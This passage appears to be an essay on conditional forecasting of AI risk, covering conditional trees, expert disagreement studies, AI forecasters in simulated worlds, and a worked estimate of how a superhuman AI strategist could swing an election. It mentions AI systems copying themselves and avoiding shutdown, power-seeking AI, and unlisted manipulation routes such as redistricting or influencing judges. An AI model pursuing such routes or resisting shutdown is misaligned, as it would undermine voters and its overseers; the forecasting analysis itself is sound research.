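1. Assume that the ability exists, and specify the system's resources and rivals.
2. Name an outcome that an outsider could check, such as a particular candidate winning an election.
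3. List the links, meaning everything that has to happen between the ability and the outcome.
4. Estimate each link from the nearest evidence, even if that evidence comes from people or from weaker AI systems.
5. Vary each estimate across its plausible range to see which one changes the answer most.

If people assume the ability exists, they can work together on what it would do even if they disagree about when it will arrive. They also have to state steps in the argument that they might otherwise skip. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: a capable system exists, organisations put it into use, and society measurably changes. In American factories, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. One forecaster might therefore predict human-level AI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be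 right. But a capable enough AI system might promote its own adoption, so we can't simply assume the same delay as for electricity.

Dividing a question can also change a forecaster's mind. Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who first gives an outcome a 10% chance, then thinks about a related event and arrives at 13%. This could happen if the event has a 20% chance, and the outcome has a 45% chance with the event and a 5% chance without it:

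0.20 × 45% + 0.80 × 5% = 13%

Hickman treats the difference between 10% and 13% as useful because it shows that the related event matters to the expert's view. Another expert might divide the same question differently. Hickman suggests that each expert estimate the probabilities in the other's version, to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

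Each link is a conditional forecast, which can be scored only if its condition comes true. Otherwise, a prediction market has to refund the bets. When the condition is met, an ordinary scoring rule works, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that forecasters then can't expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe. But forecasters who are sure a condition will never be met can't improve their score by thinking carefully about it.

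The condition in a forecast sometimes comes true sooner than forecasters expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

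Even so, we will not soon learn whether 1.5% was right, because a decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence against it. The chance of such a decade is 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%.

An experiment can sometimes help estimate one of the parts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

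A conditional forecast may also fail to show whether one event would cause another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, wars might be more likely in a future with superhuman strategists simply because an arms race produced both.

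*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) separates forecasts of what follows if an event happens from forecasts of what follows if someone makes it happen. A government deciding whether to let an AI system run a ministry needs the second kind, but real events usually can't settle such forecasts because only one history occurs.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which conditional questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for earlier events that would change their estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree sets out these events as branches, each with a new probability of the final outcome, in this case extinction.

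The team turned the answers into 75 questions with checkable results. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their views would change if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecasters' views. An alien landing might change everyone's view of the future, but it is too unlikely to make a good question.

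The score measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A forecaster's uncertainty about whether something will happen can be measured by its entropy, H, in bits. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 25% chance, and some other event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the forecaster will lower the estimate for catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, raise it to 29.7%. The uncertainty about catastrophe starts at H(0.25), or 0.81. After the forecaster learns whether the event happened, it will average 0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297), or 0.77, which is about 5% lower.

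McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. The table shows some of the results.

| Event | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
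| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.14% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The question about machine intelligence did badly, even though it is the milestone people discuss most. That may be partly because the forecasters already expected machines to reach it, so they would learn little from seeing it happen. They would learn more from events in which AI took something from people. For example, AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election would count under the second question in the table.

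The scores come from eight people's forecasts, some of which took no more than a minute. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the answers come in, starting in 2030. Even the best question leaves about 94% of the uncertainty in place, so one early warning is unlikely to settle the matter.

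The trees can also include events that are not causes of extinction. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took rights from people on this scale by 2030. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such an event might frighten governments into reducing the danger. According to the reply, only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of the institute's projects, a similar group thought that warnings involving many deaths would lower the risk. A warning can be evidence that AI is dangerous and can also lead to better precautions, so a forecaster has to estimate how much each changes the risk.

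### A disagreement that eight weeks did not settle

The institute used the same measure to study why informed people disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, held video calls in pairs and summarised each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

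The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Part of that fall came from outside the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing public and political response to AI as the reason.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

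The sceptics and the worried participants hardly disagreed about capability. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed about what would follow, including whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI system and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

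The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being at 30%, and the median worried participant put it at 40%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. But the result shows that decomposition may not produce agreement, since two people can agree that the ability will exist, understand each other's arguments and still give the later links very different values. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither group had the evidence about a superhuman strategist needed to make the other abandon its starting point.

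### AI forecasters and conditional questions

If people can't agree on the links, they might ask an AI forecaster. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("what would happen if") than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what was being asked. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better than the average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test. An AI system's near parity with human forecasters in ordinary contests is therefore a poor reason to trust its answers to conditional questions.

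AI systems may be better than people at separating causes from coincidences, because they can consider far more combinations of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country is at war, give 1,024 possible situations. A person would never forecast them all, but a program could, and it could then compare situations that differ only in who won the election. This method would still miss any cause that was not among the ten facts. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

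Forecasts can be scored in simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, and continued each one a thousand times with different random events. Twenty-four AI models made forecasts from a report on each game, then revised them after being given one fact about the future. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals, and no model beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used results from other games.

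In a simulated epidemic, by contrast, all 23 models in the comparison did better than a rule that ignored a vaccination campaign. The effect of a vaccine is well understood, and the report gave the models the main facts about the disease. The models also did worse than the simple rule on Freeciv questions that had no "if" condition, so much of their trouble was with the game itself rather than with conditional questions.

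A forecast about a superhuman strategist has more in common with the Freeciv game, but it is harder because the game's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real rivals would adapt. In a third simulation, of a city, every model overestimated rare events. For events with an average chance of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30%. That would be a serious fault in forecasting catastrophes, but Lee and colleagues ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed and did not test the specialised systems that do best in forecasting contests.

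### An illustrative election

Could a superhuman campaign strategist swing an election? Suppose one side in a close two-party race has such a system, the other doesn't, and the system tries to win by talking to voters. The calculation below is only an illustration. It multiplies four links:

shift = reach × effect per person × share that lasts × share left after rivals respond

In the campaign Tadepalli described, 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot's texts. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved opinion on basic income by 21 points. If we ignore decay and rivals for now, the average shift across all voters is 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 points. If the strategist could somehow reach 30% of voters, the shift would be 6.3 points.

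| Voters reached | Effect per person (points) | Share that lasts | Share left after rivals respond | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0.36 |
| 1.7% | 42 | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 21 | 100% | 100% | 6.3 |
| 30% | 21 | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.3 |

The size of the shift depends more on how many voters the strategist reaches than on how persuasive it is. If it reaches 1.7% of voters, doubling the effect of each conversation adds about a third of a point. Even if it won over every one of them, the shift could not exceed 1.7 points. Reaching 30% of voters instead would multiply the shift by almost 18, which is more than any improvement in the arguments could achieve.

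The 21 points are also too generous, because they measure opinion on a policy, and someone can come to like basic income and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. The last row of the table instead uses four points, roughly the change in support for a candidate after a short chat in the 2024 presidential study. If half of that is lost to decay and half of the rest to rivals, reaching 30% of voters moves the result by only 0.3 points. That could still matter in a very close race, especially since a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes.

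The strategist can partly control how much the persuasive effect decays. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, but a campaign can hold its conversations in the final week. How rivals would respond is the hardest part to estimate. If the other side soon acquired an equally good system, the effects of the two might cancel out, and the number of people reached would hardly matter.

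The links also affect one another. People who answer a stranger's text may be unusually open to persuasion, or they may already support the candidate. The 21-point effect comes from people who had agreed to join a study and had used the chatbot for weeks. If the strategist reached 30% of voters, most of them would be people who now ignore campaign texts and would probably be harder to persuade. For this route, the 6.3-point estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

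Still, the exercise helps us decide what to look for. Better scores on persuasion tests should change the forecast only a little, but a deal between a campaign and the maker of a popular AI assistant should change it a lot, because it could give the strategist an audience that already listens to the assistant.

### Routes that nobody listed

A superhuman strategist might see the same problem with reach and not rely on conversations. It could recruit a better candidate, or persuade a small party to withdraw in return for a place in government. It could also work for years to change who may vote or where the district boundaries run. Some of these methods require persuading only a dozen people. The calculation therefore estimates what one method would achieve, not what a strategist who can choose among methods would achieve.

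Lower and upper bounds help limit this problem. The lower bound comes from methods whose results are known, such as Binder's honest deals. If an ordinary campaign could gain half a point by choosing its candidate better, a superhuman strategist with the same access should gain at least that much.

Physical and institutional limits set the upper bound. Nobody can win more votes than there are voters, and chaos rules out plans that depend on predicting a long series of precise events. Institutional limits are less firm. For instance, a court can overturn an unlawful rule change, but a patient strategist might influence who becomes a judge. Forecasters should also check each supposed upper bound, because some, like Stockfish's record without a queen, only look like limits.

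The two bounds may be far apart, and the forecaster still has to choose a number between them. That number should include an explicit allowance for routes that nobody listed. Suppose the listed routes together give the strategist's side a 5% chance of an upset it would not otherwise have achieved. If a share s of all such upsets would come through unlisted routes, the total chance is

5% / (1 − s)

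With s at 30%, the total is about 7%. With s at 80%, it is 25%.

The value of s is guesswork, and someone who wants an alarming answer can get one by raising it. But leaving the allowance out sets s to zero, which is a worse guess because it assumes that people have already thought of everything a better strategist might do. There is good reason to publish the result both with and without the allowance, so that readers can see that 20 of the 25 percentage points come from a judgment about the unknown, and can substitute their own.

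The same reasoning applies to defenders. Voters, courts and rivals may also respond in ways that nobody listed, and each such response could block a route that looks promising. A forecaster who allows for unlisted moves only by the attacker will overestimate the danger.

Historians could improve the guess by asking people to list the possible routes to past election upsets, using only what was known beforehand, and counting how often the real route was missing. Forecasters could also use a method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 12 routes, the other lists ten, and eight appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only three appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 40, of which they would have found 19.

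Both methods probably give too low a figure for a superhuman strategist. Human strategists produced the upsets in the historical record, and two human teams may overlook the same routes for the same reasons. Adding a team of AI systems would be a useful check. If it kept finding workable routes that both human teams had missed, forecasters should raise the allowance.
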